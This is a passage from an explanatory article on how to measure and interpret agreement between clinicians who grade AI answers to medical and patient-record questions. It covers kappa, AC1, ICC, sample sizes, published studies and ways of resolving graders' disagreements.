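But the low kappa also reflects a practical problem. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, each of these clinicians will mark 45 of them incorrect, along with 95 good answers. About two-thirds of the answers each clinician marks incorrect are therefore correct. The clinicians are as skilled as before, but their "incorrect" labels are much less trustworthy because so few answers are wrong. In Gwet's example, the raters between them classified seven people as lacking the trait, but didn't agree on any of the seven. If those seven were possible medication errors, a hospital would learn more from the kappa of −0.03 than from the 0.94.

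AC1 can also be high when graders don't read the answers. If two graders each marked a random 87.5% of answers correct without reading them, their AC1 would be about 0.72, almost as high as the 0.74 in the lopsided set. Gwet assumed that guesses split evenly, which may be true when a grader is puzzled but not when a tired grader marks everything correct by default.

The paradox appears in Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues' *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), an Apple study of what health benchmarks contain. GPT-5.2 tagged consumer health questions by risk, purpose and topic, and two physicians rated on a five-point scale whether each tag was reasonable. Depending on the type of tag, they gave identical ratings 83% to 87% of the time, but kappa was 0.00 to 0.18. Rajkomar and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the paradox, since the average rating was above 4.8 out of 5,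 and conclude that the physicians genuinely agreed.

That conclusion is half right, because the physicians agreed that nearly all the tags were good, which is what the study needed to establish, but hardly agreed at all about which were bad. The published figures for 194 tags imply that 11 got a rating below 4, the cut-off for "reasonable", from at least one physician, and that only one of these got such a rating from both. Rajkomar and colleagues say the disagreements were always borderline, such as 3 against 4. But they also report that the ratings were within one point of each other only 94% to 97% of the time, so a few must have been further apart.

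Kappa can also be high when most answers get the same label. For *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues had five clinicians label 252 chatbot answers to general questions about diabetic kidney disease as safe or potentially unsafe. By majority vote, 88% were safe, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.854. Kappa could be that high only if the clinicians mostly agreed about which answers were unsafe.

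### One grader and the average of several

For scores on a scale, such as accuracy from 1 to 5, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It compares the real differences between answers with the differences that come from the graders. Variance is a measure of spread. If V is the variance between answers and E is the variance that graders add through differing strictness and inconsistency, then for a single grader:

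ICC = V / (V + E)

If every answer deserves a 4 or a 5, V is small and the ICC will be low even when graders are rarely more than a point apart. Lopsided grades therefore affect the ICC in much the same way as they affect kappa.

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six forms of the ICC, two for each of three study designs. One form is for a single grader's score and the other is for the average of several graders' scores. In the first design, different graders score different answers. In the second, the same graders score every answer and are treated as a sample from a wider pool of possible graders. In the third, the same graders also score every answer, but they are the only graders of interest. A hospital that will later use other clinicians as graders usually needs the second design. Researchers write its single-grader form as ICC(2,1) and its form for the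 average of five graders as ICC(2,5).

The difference between the two can be large. For accuracy in the kidney disease study, Yu and colleagues report an ICC(2,1) of 0.647 and an ICC(2,5) of 0.902 from the same scores. The second figure follows from the first. Averaging the scores of k graders leaves V unchanged but divides E by k, because high and low scores partly cancel out. If the total variance is 1, V is 0.647 and E is 0.353. With five graders, E shrinks to 0.353 / 5 = 0.071, and the ICC becomes 0.647 / (0.647 + 0.071), or 0.90. In general, if r is the ICC for a single grader:

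ICC for the average of k graders = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By this formula, two graders would reach 0.79 and three 0.85, so most of the benefit comes from the first few graders. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the graders share, such as missing a drug interaction that none of them knows about.

Yu and colleagues compared the chatbots by their average scores, so 0.902 was the right reliability figure to use. A hospital that copies the scoring method but has only one clinician grade each answer should expect a reliability of about 0.65 for accuracy, below the 0.75 they treated as the minimum acceptable. Kappa also describes single graders, so the 0.854 for safety measures how well individual clinicians matched each other. The majority label from all five was probably more reliable.

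### Words such as "moderate" and "substantial"

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977).

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

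The scale gives readers who rarely see kappa a rough idea of whether a value is high or low. But its boundaries are arbitrary, as Landis and Koch acknowledged, and crossing one, such as from 0.60 to 0.61, has no medical significance. The scale's descriptions also don't show the effect of lopsided labels. Agreement in the lopsided set is "slight" by kappa, "moderate" by PABAK and "substantial" by AC1, although all three are calculated from the same 400 labels.

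Researchers don't apply the labels for agreement consistently. Soni and Demner-Fushman call a kappa of 0.347 "moderate", which Landis and Koch would call fair. Yu and colleagues describe 0.854 as "substantial", while Rajkomar and colleagues call anything above 0.8 "almost perfect". It is better to give the number and explain what it means for the decision at hand. A hospital's safety committee learns much more from "When one clinician failed an answer, the other failed it 20% of the time" than from "slight agreement".

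### Confidence intervals and the number of answers

A different sample of 200 answers would have given slightly different results, and a 95% confidence interval shows how much they could vary. In both examples, the interval for percent agreement runs from about 74% to 86%.

Kappa needs a more complicated formula. A simple version of its standard error, which appears in the online notes *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations*, is:

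standard error = √(A × (1 − A) / n) / (1 − C)

Here n is the number of answers, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of kappa. In the balanced set, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.71. In the lopsided set, 1 − C is much smaller, so the interval is wider, from −0.17 to 0.34.

The simple formula treats C as known, although C is also estimated from the sample. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, found that the formulas then in use were wrong and usually gave intervals that were too wide. Their corrected formula leaves the balanced interval unchanged but narrows the lopsided one to between −0.08 and 0.25, which still includes zero, the value for agreement no better than chance.

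Estimating kappa to within 0.10 takes about 250 answers if they resemble the balanced set and about 530 if they resemble the lopsided one, according to the corrected formula. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

Agreement on "incorrect" depends on even fewer answers. In the lopsided set, only the 45 answers that at least one clinician marked incorrect provide any information about it. The 20% therefore has an interval of roughly 9% to 38%, compared with 73% to 85% for the balanced set's 80%. A hospital should plan its sample around the number of wrong answers it expects to find. If its tool resembles the lopsided example, it will need about 450 answers to get 100 that at least one clinician marks incorrect.

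It takes less work to include extra answers that are likely to be wrong. Philipp and colleagues drew four-fifths of their sample from exam questions for which none of the five models had reproduced the reference answer word for word. This gives graders more errors to disagree about, but the resulting kappa applies only to that mix of right and wrong answers. By Gwet's formula, the same two clinicians would have a kappa of 0.64 on a sample in which half the answers are wrong, but 0.25 in daily use if 5% of answers are wrong.

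With many graders, a *bootstrap* is easier to use. A computer repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data. Philipp and colleagues randomly drew 200 questions from their original set of 200, allowing repeats, and recalculated agreement each time. After 1,000 rounds, they took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of labels for the small model Gemma 3 4B, with a kappa of 0.618 and an interval of 0.51 to 0.71. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, they agreed on only 82.9% of labels, but kappa was higher at 0.656, with a narrower interval of 0.60 to 0.71. The smaller model got only 13.6% of its answers right, so its labels were lopsided in the other direction, toward wrong answers.

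These intervals account for variation in the choice of questions but not in the choice of physicians, as Philipp and colleagues point out. Ten questions about one patient also aren't independent, because a confusing letter in that patient's record may cause graders to disagree on several of them. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole patients, with all their questions. A hospital that tests 500 questions on 20 patients gets a much less precise result than 500 independent questions would give.

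### What a report should state

A report on agreement between graders should include:

- the number of graders, their professions, how many graded each answer, and whether they worked independently
- the number of answers and of patients, and whether the sample includes extra answers that were likely to be wrong
- for each pair of graders, how many answers both marked correct, how many both marked incorrect, and how many they split on in each direction, since readers can calculate every other statistic for binary labels from these counts
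- percent agreement, with agreement on "correct" and on "incorrect" given separately
- the full name of the coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa or ICC(2,1), because "kappa" alone could mean several things
- whether the figure describes one grader or the average of several, and which of these the hospital will use in practice
- a 95% confidence interval and the method behind it
- the number of missing and "cannot judge" grades and how the analysis treated them, because graders abstain more often on hard questions, and leaving those out can make agreement look better
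- separate results for each criterion, since graders may agree well on accuracy and badly on omissions

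## How far clinicians agree in published studies

In published studies, agreement on grades for medical answers ranges from about zero to above 0.9. Few of these studies use patient records, and agreement in the largest one that does is in the lower half of that range.

### The 28-system study

Soni and Demner-Fushman had graders judge 2,800 answers from 28 systems to questions about 100 ArchEHR-QA cases, the collection that includes the antibiotics case. Twenty-four of the systems were entries in a 2025 research competition, and the other four were the researchers' own baselines. Three medical students from a pool of 26 graded each answer, so the results describe trained students, not practising clinicians. A physician reviewed each student's first five answers and corrected obvious mistakes but left differences of opinion alone. The students then worked independently, without discussing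 the answers.

Each criterion had three labels, which the researchers reduced to two. They counted "partially" as "yes" on whether the response answered the question, and "refutes" and "conflicting" as "no" on the other two criteria.

| Criterion | Pairs that agree, three labels | Fleiss' kappa, three labels | Pairs that agree, two labels | Fleiss' kappa, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 58.1% | 0.347 | 83.8% | 0.545 |
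| Uses the evidence | 76.5% | 0.222 | 78.1% | 0.236 |
| Uses general knowledge | 62.2% | 0.159 | 66.1% | 0.147 |

Merging labels greatly reduced disagreement about whether an answer addressed the question, but barely reduced it on the other criteria, because the students confused different labels on different criteria. On whether an answer addressed the question, two students disagreed 41.9% of the time before "yes" and "partially" were merged and 16.2% after. The 25.7-point difference is the share of pairs in which one student chose "yes" and the other "partially", which accounts for 61% of the disagreements on this criterion. On evidence, merging the two failing labels reduced disagreement by only 1.6 points from 23.5%, because nearly all the disagreements were between "yes" and one of those labels.

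For general knowledge, kappa fell slightly because the merger raised chance agreement from 55% to 60%. The merged label is also hard to interpret because it groups answers that add no general knowledge, which is not an error, with answers that add false knowledge.

The main result also depends on whether partial answers count as correct. Of the 8,400 judgements on whether an answer addressed the question, 45.5% were "yes", 31.4% "partially" and 23.1% "no". The share counted as correct is therefore 45.5% without partial answers and 76.9% with them.

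Counting partial answers as failures would also have lowered agreement. Students who split between "yes" and "partially" would then have disagreed on whether the answer passed, so pairs of students would have agreed at most 74.3% of the time, with a kappa of at most 0.48. Passing partial answers therefore gives a hospital a higher score and better agreement from the same grades, but some of those answers may have left out something the doctor needed.

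The students agreed least about the most serious faults. They used "refutes", the label for an answer that the note contradicts, 615 times, but at least two students chose it for only 101 answers. Those answers account for at most 303 of the labels, so at least half the time that a student chose "refutes", neither of the other two did. For "conflicting", which covers false general knowledge and hallucinations, a student was alone in choosing the label at least 62% of the time. But when a student marked an answer "no" for failing to address the question, at least one other student agreed at least 60% of the time.

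Some of these lone labels probably come from the overlap between the definitions of "yes" and "refutes". Others may be real errors that only one student noticed. The counts don't show which are which, but a hospital would need to know, because only a missed contradiction is a safety problem.

### Ten physicians and exam-style questions

The MedQADE physicians agreed somewhat better, with an average agreement of 84.1% and an average kappa of 0.612 across the 45 possible pairs. Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians grade five models' answers to the same 200 exam-style questions, without discussion or calibration. None of the questions involved a patient's record.

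Two physicians graded the answers to each of the other 3,600 questions, and 2,770 of the 18,000 answers (15.4%) had no majority label. That is close to the 15.9% disagreement in the smaller set of 200 questions, so that set doesn't seem to have been unusual.

The same physicians agreed much less about whether a question was easy, medium or hard, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208. Philipp and colleagues asked for perceived difficulty, which depends on what each physician knows. A more concrete definition may improve agreement. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three internists rated 50 patient-record questions by how many steps of retrieval and reasoning each needed, from finding a single fact to combining four or more. Their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. Alpha and kappa aren't directly comparable, but a hospital that wants to report accuracy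 on "hard" questions separately would do better to define difficulty by the number of steps than by physicians' impressions.

### Two record-based studies with high agreement

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, report a kappa of 0.85 for answers about patient records. In February and March 2025, they asked seven models 12 set questions about each discharge summary in 50 inpatient records from ten Chinese hospitals. Six questions required facts such as the reason for admission, four required summaries such as a timeline of the disease, and two required inferences, including whether the record contained errors.

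Two specialists in the relevant field marked each answer "agree" or "disagree" without seeing each other's marks or the name of the model. When their marks differed, they then conferred with a third doctor to settle the disagreement. The best model, a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot, answered 92.5% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 90.8%, though newer models have overtaken both.

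The high kappa reflects real agreement. If about one answer in eight failed, as the published accuracies roughly suggest, a kappa of 0.85 means the specialists agreed on about 97% of the answers, and when one failed an answer, the other did too about 87% of the time.

However, the agreement figure combines easy and hard questions. Every model scored above 90% on extracting facts, but accuracy on inferences ranged from 58% to 87%. The specialists disagreed on 3% of the 4,200 answers, or 126. If all 126 were among the 700 inferences, the specialists would have agreed on only 82% of those. They also had to write an explanation when they marked "disagree" but not when they marked "agree". That may have discouraged both from failing borderline answers, which would raise agreement without making the grades more accurate.

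Graders also agreed closely on the correctness of answers from MedEduChat, the Mayo Clinic chatbot for prostate cancer patients, but less closely on the other criteria. Hao and colleagues had a medical physicist, a radiation oncologist and a specialist in cancer education independently grade its 85 answers from 1 to 3. The average alpha was 0.84 for correctness, 0.66 for safety, 0.62 for whether the answer was ready for a patient to read, and 0.40 for how well it fitted the particular patient.

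The alpha of 0.84 is less reliable than it looks. Hao and colleagues report it as a mean with a standard deviation of 0.29, so they must have calculated alpha several times, presumably once for each patient's chat. Alpha can't exceed 1, so at least one of the values must have been 0.55 or lower. Twelve patients shared their chats, with about seven answers each, and nearly all the answers got top marks for correctness. With so few answers and so little variation, changing one grade can change alpha a lot.

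### Physicians and HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, provides far more physician grades than any of these studies, although it doesn't test answers to questions about hospital records. Physicians read a conversation about health and judge whether the model's reply meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Each of the 29,511 cases paired one reply with one criterion, and nearly all had two graders. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which implies a kappa of about 0.36.

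Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a lower range for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, from the original HealthBench paper. This range is compatible with the 78% figure if it refers to macro F1, the unweighted average of agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met". Agreement calculated from the overall figures is about 85% on "met" but only 51% on "not met", which averages 68%. *MeditronFO* (2026) calculated macro F1 from the same set of judgements and reports 0.672 for the physicians. The 67% and 78% figures are therefore different measures of agreement between the same physicians, and the 67% figure gives more weight to "not met" judgements.

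Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of the disagreement. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in labels, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the individual case, or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Some physicians may have been inconsistent, but none graded the same case twice, so how often this happened is unknown. The reanalysis cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice and repeated a diagnosis of atypia 53% of the time.

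HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, has 525 tasks written by physicians. Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated the criteria over three rounds, according to *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*, published by Corti, which sells a competing product. Several rounds of review should make the criteria clearer, but they don't establish how often two physicians working separately would give a reply the same grade.

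### The main studies compared

In *BanTMedQA* (2026), two general practitioners graded answers to Bangla medical questions against reference answers. They gave the same grade 62.5% of the time, and their grades were within one level of each other 93.8% of the time.

| Study and task | Graders | Labels | Reference answer shown | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soni and Demner-Fushman: questions about hospital stays | 26 medical students, three per answer | Three, later merged into two | None mentioned; students had the note excerpt | Fleiss' kappa 0.545, 0.236 and 0.147 with two labels |
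| Yang and colleagues: 12 set questions on each of 50 records | Two specialists per field | Agree or disagree | None mentioned | Cohen's kappa 0.85 |
| Hao and colleagues: patients' questions to a chatbot linked to their records | Three professionals | 1 to 3 | No; graders had a summary of the record | Alpha 0.84 for correctness, 0.40 for fit to the patient |
| Philipp and colleagues: exam-style questions, no records | Ten physicians | Correct, incorrect or abstain | Yes | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.612 |
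| HealthBench: health conversations | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Criterion met or not met | No; graders had a written criterion | 77.5% agreement, kappa about 0.36 |
| *BanTMedQA*: general medical questions, no records | Two general practitioners | Graded scale | Yes | Weighted kappa 0.76 |

The weighted kappa of 0.76 gives credit for near misses, so it doesn't mean that those two practitioners agreed better than the MedQADE physicians.

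### Whether narrower questions explain the spread

Comparing agreement on different criteria is fairest within one study, because the graders and the answers stay the same. Hao and colleagues' graders agreed much better on correctness than on fit to the patient. In the kidney disease study by Yu and colleagues, the intraclass correlation for a single grader was 0.841 to 0.855 on three standard instruments for rating health information, but 0.647 for accuracy and 0.552 for empathy. The physicians in CQA-Eval agreed well on correctness but poorly on whether an answer explained the risks.

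Clinicians can show almost no agreement when they grade broad impressions. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, clinicians rated answers to simulated emergency questions. They approved of most answers on every quality but barely agreed on which answers were better, with intraclass correlations of 0.021 for completeness, 0.054 for length, −0.175 for empathy and −0.180 for clarity.

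Graders can disagree even when the question is narrow. Whether an answer uses the evidence in a short note seems narrow, but the students' kappa for it was 0.236. Graders also need labels that don't overlap.

Graders also need a shared idea of what an answer should contain, and physicians often lack one. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Other physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group graded the answers. On average, these answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria. The cases were hard because the researchers had dropped those on which models did well, and few doctors would write an answer long enough to cover 30 points. Even so, a grader who fails an answer for an omission may be applying a standard that another doctor's answer wouldn't meet.

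Physicians had separately sorted many of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, and 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. This is encouraging for hospitals, because they can supply missing information even though they can't remove medical uncertainty. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions alone won't bring graders close to full agreement.

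### Reference answers and discussion

Access to a reference answer doesn't explain the spread in agreement. The MedQADE physicians had one and reached a kappa of 0.612, while Yang and colleagues describe none for the record questions and report 0.85. MedQADE's questions called for medical knowledge, whereas the specialists in China could check most answers against a discharge summary, so the comparison doesn't show that reference answers are useless. Isolating their effect would require giving two groups of graders the same answers and showing the reference answer to only one group, which none of the studies in the table did.

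Yang and colleagues' specialists and Hao and colleagues' three graders reached high agreement while working independently. The medical students agreed less than the MedQADE physicians, even though the students had a physician's feedback on their early grades and the MedQADE physicians had no calibration. Practice can help with a particular task, but an initial check of five answers is evidently not enough to make students interpret "partially" the same way.

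Experience may matter more, since the specialists graded answers in their own field and the students had never practised independently. But Hao and colleagues' graders came from three professions and agreed well on correctness. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians grading HealthBench didn't do detectably better within their own specialty, but this is a weak test because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

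### Lopsided labels

Kappa is lower when most items get the same label, and in some studies this accounts for most of the low figure. For *EHR-Complex* (2026), two people checked whether 500 test questions about a database of patient records were valid, rather than grading a model's answers. They agreed on 93.0%, but each had accepted about 95%, so kappa was only 0.25. Of the 42 questions that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 7. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, graders gave 108 of 110 answers to general patient questions the same score for clinical risk. Weighted kappa was 0.491, with a confidence interval from −0.019 to 1.000. The study could hardly measure agreement on risky answers because nearly every answer was in the same category.

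The next table compares the larger studies on a common measure. The last column shows the chance that a second grader also fails an answer that the first has failed. The figures are approximate because they are based on published averages and the assumption that graders are equally strict.

| Study | Share of grades that fail | Two graders agree | Second grader also fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 systems, answers the question (partial answers pass) | 23% | 84% | 65% |
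| 28 systems, uses the evidence | 17% | 78% | 37% |
| MedQADE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 80% | 71% |
| MedQADE, Gemma 3 4B | 83% | 89% | 93% |
| HealthBench | 23% | 78% | 51% |
| Chinese record study | 12% | 97% | 87% |

Lopsided labels explain the small gaps in kappa but not the large ones. The students agreed 83.8% of the time on whether an answer addressed the question, almost the same as the MedQADE physicians' 84.1%, but their kappa was lower (0.545 compared with 0.612). The Chinese study has the highest kappa in the table even though its labels were the most lopsided, which should have lowered it. This is probably because half its questions asked for plainly stated facts. In the cardiac registry study, where the answers were mostly coded values, two trained readers agreed about 98% of the time.

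### Weak models that are easy to fail

MedQADE shows the effect of weak models most clearly, because the same ten physicians graded all five models. The accuracy column covers all 3,800 questions, and the agreement columns cover the 200 that every physician graded. All five models are now out of date.

| Model | Correct answers | Physicians agree | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 80.1% | 0.555 |
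| GPT-5 Nano | 56.6% | 80.4% | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.1% | 82.9% | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 87.9% | 0.644 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.8% | 89.1% | 0.618 |

Percent agreement rises steadily as the models get worse, because graders readily agree to fail a plainly wrong answer. Kappa shows no steady trend, but it is lowest for the two best models. Borgohain and Mariathas similarly found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad replies and split on borderline ones. That result is partly automatic, because the study used the same votes to measure both a reply's quality and the physicians' agreement.

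The models behind the Chinese result answered most questions correctly, so poor performance can't explain it. Agreement also doesn't always fall as answers improve. In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, three clinicians graded answers from three systems. Kappa was 0.747 for short answers from a database of linked medical facts, and 0.936 for longer answers that combined those facts with retrieved text. The paper first describes the short answers as easy to classify but later attributes the borderline grades to them. The second account fits the results better, because when the researchers counted an answer as accurate only if all three clinicians accepted it, accuracy fell by 14.4 points for the short answers and by 2.4 points for the longer ones.

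MedQADE's main lesson for hospitals is that agreement measured on an old or weak model may not hold for a better one. As a tool improves, its obvious errors disappear first, so clinicians disagree about a larger share of the failures that remain. A hospital that replaces the model behind its tool should therefore measure agreement again on the new model's answers.

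## Settling disagreements between graders

When two graders label the same answer differently, it makes sense to look for the cause before choosing how to settle the disagreement. Asking a third person to vote is quickest, and it can correct a careless click. A vote is much less useful if the graders disagree because the record contradicts itself, since someone then has to find out which entry is right.

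### Finding the cause

| Cause | How it shows itself | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed passage | One grader cites a line that the other never opened | Show both graders the line and have them grade again |
| Conflict within the record | Each grader cites a real entry, and the entries disagree | Trace both entries to their source, then correct the reference answer or accept an answer that reports the conflict |
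| Different readings of the question | The graders agree on the facts but expected different answers | Ask whoever posed the question, or accept both readings |
| Different thresholds for "good enough" | The graders list the same faults, but only one fails the answer | Change the instruction and regrade every answer it affects |
| Lack of specialist knowledge | Disputes cluster in one specialty, or a grader can't give the medical reason for a label | Have a specialist decide |
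| Slip | The label contradicts the grader's own comment | Let the grader correct it |

The cause of a disagreement is rarely clear from the labels alone. Suppose a tool answers that the invented patient with atrial fibrillation takes warfarin, and two graders disagree about whether that is correct. One may have missed the March letter that replaced warfarin with apixaban. Or both may have read it but disagreed because a later letter from another clinic still lists warfarin. Graders should note which lines of the record they relied on as they grade, so that someone can later tell these cases apart.

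Many disagreements matter little. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), oncologists wrote reference answers, rather than grading a model's, for 500 questions about 100 patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Two oncologists answered each question separately and agreed on 65.2%. A senior haematologist reviewed the other 174 questions, settled 143 and dropped 31. The published percentages imply that the two answers were equivalent in 56 of the 143 and that the difference was clinically insignificant in 52. Only 12 were clinically significant disagreements. These categories describe how much a disagreement mattered, not what caused it, but they suggest that a hospital could avoid many disputes by stating beforehand which differences don't count.

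Sometimes nobody can find out why graders disagreed. For *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, a senior physician reviewed 74 exam answers on which one human grader had contradicted seven automated graders, along with 15 that all six human graders had marked. Some disagreements arose because graders had different thresholds, such as whether to accept an answer that had the expected information but also errors in the extra material. Others seemed specific to a single answer, and some had no identifiable cause. A hospital's list of causes therefore needs an "unknown" category.

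### Discussion to consensus

In a discussion, the graders show each other the passages they relied on and try to agree on a label. Matheson and colleagues had their registry abstractors reconcile answers this way. Discussion works well when a grader has missed a passage, because a grader who sees it will usually change the label at once. It also reveals vague instructions.

The main weakness of settling disagreements by discussion is that a junior doctor may give way to a consultant who is wrong. A stubborn grader can also wear down a careful one. It helps if the less senior grader speaks first, if both cite the record before giving an opinion, and if they are allowed to leave the answer unresolved. The team also has to keep the labels from before the discussion to measure agreement, because the labels will always match once the graders have talked until they agree.

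### A further expert

A hospital can instead send disputed answers to someone with more experience or the right specialty. This makes sense when the graders lack specialist knowledge, but it gives one person a lot of influence. In MedQADE, the set of exam-style questions, Philipp and colleagues called in a tenth physician whenever the first two physicians' grades produced no majority label. If those two had split evenly, the tenth physician's vote decided the label, so that person's strictness could shift the results for all the disputed answers.

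Experts also disagree with each other. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, which covers chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, two medical experts independently reviewed 114 passages that an earlier check had flagged as possibly wrong, and disagreed on 22. Professional fact-checkers, who looked up published evidence, disagreed on 66 of 203.

An expert who reviews only disputed answers can miss errors that every grader overlooked. In the same study, at least two first-pass graders marked most sections, and when they all agreed, they almost always agreed that there was no error. GPT-5 then searched the text and added 389 sections that the first-pass graders had neither flagged nor disputed, out of 834 sent for review. Medical experts confirmed an error in about 90% of all the sections GPT-5 flagged. That figure may be too high, because the experts read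 the comments on each suspected error before labeling it, and nearly every section they reviewed was already suspected of containing an error. Even so, the first-pass graders clearly missed many errors without disagreeing.

The choice of which answers to send to an expert can also bias the result. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, 67 doctors reviewed the records of patients who had died and discussed with an expert every death that seemed at least partly avoidable. This reduced false alarms, but catching the avoidable deaths they missed would have required a similar check on the deaths they judged unavoidable. Similarly, a hospital that has an expert review only the "incorrect" labels will tend to make its tool look better.

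### Majority vote

Majority vote is cheap and needs no meeting. Suppose three graders are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

The majority is therefore right 94% of the time, and with five such graders it would be right 97% of the time.

The gain shrinks if the graders make the same mistakes. If the fact that decides an answer is in an old scanned letter that none of them opens, all three will give the same wrong label, and the vote can't correct it. The table shows this effect as three graders share more of their errors, with each still right 85% of the time.

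| Share of each grader's errors that all three make together | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One-third | 92% |
| Two-thirds | 89% |
| All | 85% |

If two-thirds of the errors are shared, all the graders are wrong on the same 10% of answers, so adding more graders of the same kind cannot raise the majority vote's accuracy above 90%. These answers also look the most certain because the graders vote unanimously on them.

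A majority vote can be much less accurate than it would be if graders made their errors independently. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) includes a data set from outside medicine in which ten online workers judged whether one statement followed from another. The average worker was right 84% of the time. With ten independent workers of that quality, the majority would be right about 99% of the time, but the actual majority was right only 89% of the time. Some workers labelled far more items than others, which may explain part of the gap, but items that mislead many people probably explain much of it.

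When errors are hard to spot, a majority vote can catch fewer of them than a single grader would. If each of three graders independently notices 40% of the answers that contradict the record, a majority vote will catch only 35% of them. Failing an answer whenever anyone flags it would catch 78%, but if each grader also wrongly flags 5% of good answers, this rule would fail 14% of those. Having someone check every flag against the record removes most of these false alarms and keeps most of the benefit of the stricter rule.

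### Estimating each grader's reliability

Majority vote treats all graders as equally good. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind, because clinicians who record the same fact about a patient can differ. For binary labels, the method works like this:

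1. Treat the majority label of each answer as provisionally true.
2. Estimate the share of answers that are wrong. For each grader, also estimate how often they fail wrong answers and how often they fail good ones.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is wrong.
4. Replace the provisional labels with these probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

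Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and every grader fails 2% of good answers. Grader A catches 90% of wrong answers, while B and C each catch 40%. A alone would fail a wrong answer in 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 3.2% of cases, and a good answer in 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 1.7% of cases. An answer that only A fails therefore has about a 65% probability of being wrong. If A also caught only 40% of wrong answers, the probability would be about 45%. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this method when graders have different patterns of error.

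MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a simpler related method. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed it to identify online workers who click any label to get paid (*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, 2013). It assumes that a grader either gives the right label or picks one out of habit, regardless of the right answer, and it uses the pattern of agreement between graders to estimate how often each grader does either. On three sets of language tasks with known answers, MACE's labels were correct 93%, 94% and 99% of the time, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for majority vote.

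Newer comparisons also find small gains. Wullschleger and colleagues tested majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method, MACE and several related models on six data sets with known answers, none of them about patient records. The best method varied between data sets, and the margins were small. Wullschleger and colleagues also warn that such models can underrate people who hold valid minority views. For example, a pharmacist could look unreliable for being the only grader to notice drug interactions.

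Both methods assume that graders' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, so three graders who overlook the same letter will look accurate. Both also need graders to label many of the same answers. When three graders give binary labels to every answer, the eight possible combinations of labels provide seven independent proportions. Dawid and Skene's method must estimate seven unknowns from these (two error rates per grader and the share of wrong answers), which leaves no data to test its assumptions. With only two graders, there are more unknowns than proportions.

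### How the rule changed one result fourfold

Soni and Demner-Fushman's 28-system study shows how much the choice of rule can matter. They used two ways to combine the three labels that students gave each answer for its use of evidence. The label "refutes" means the note contradicts the answer.

| Label for use of evidence | By majority | By MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| No | 5.7% | 13.2% |
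| Refutes | 3.6% | 14.0% |
| No majority | 2.4% | – |

Majority vote labeled 101 answers "refutes", meaning that they contradicted the note, while MACE gave 393 answers that label. At least 292 answers therefore got the label from MACE although at most one student had chosen it. Only 68 answers had no majority, so MACE overrode a different label that two students had agreed on for at least 224 answers.

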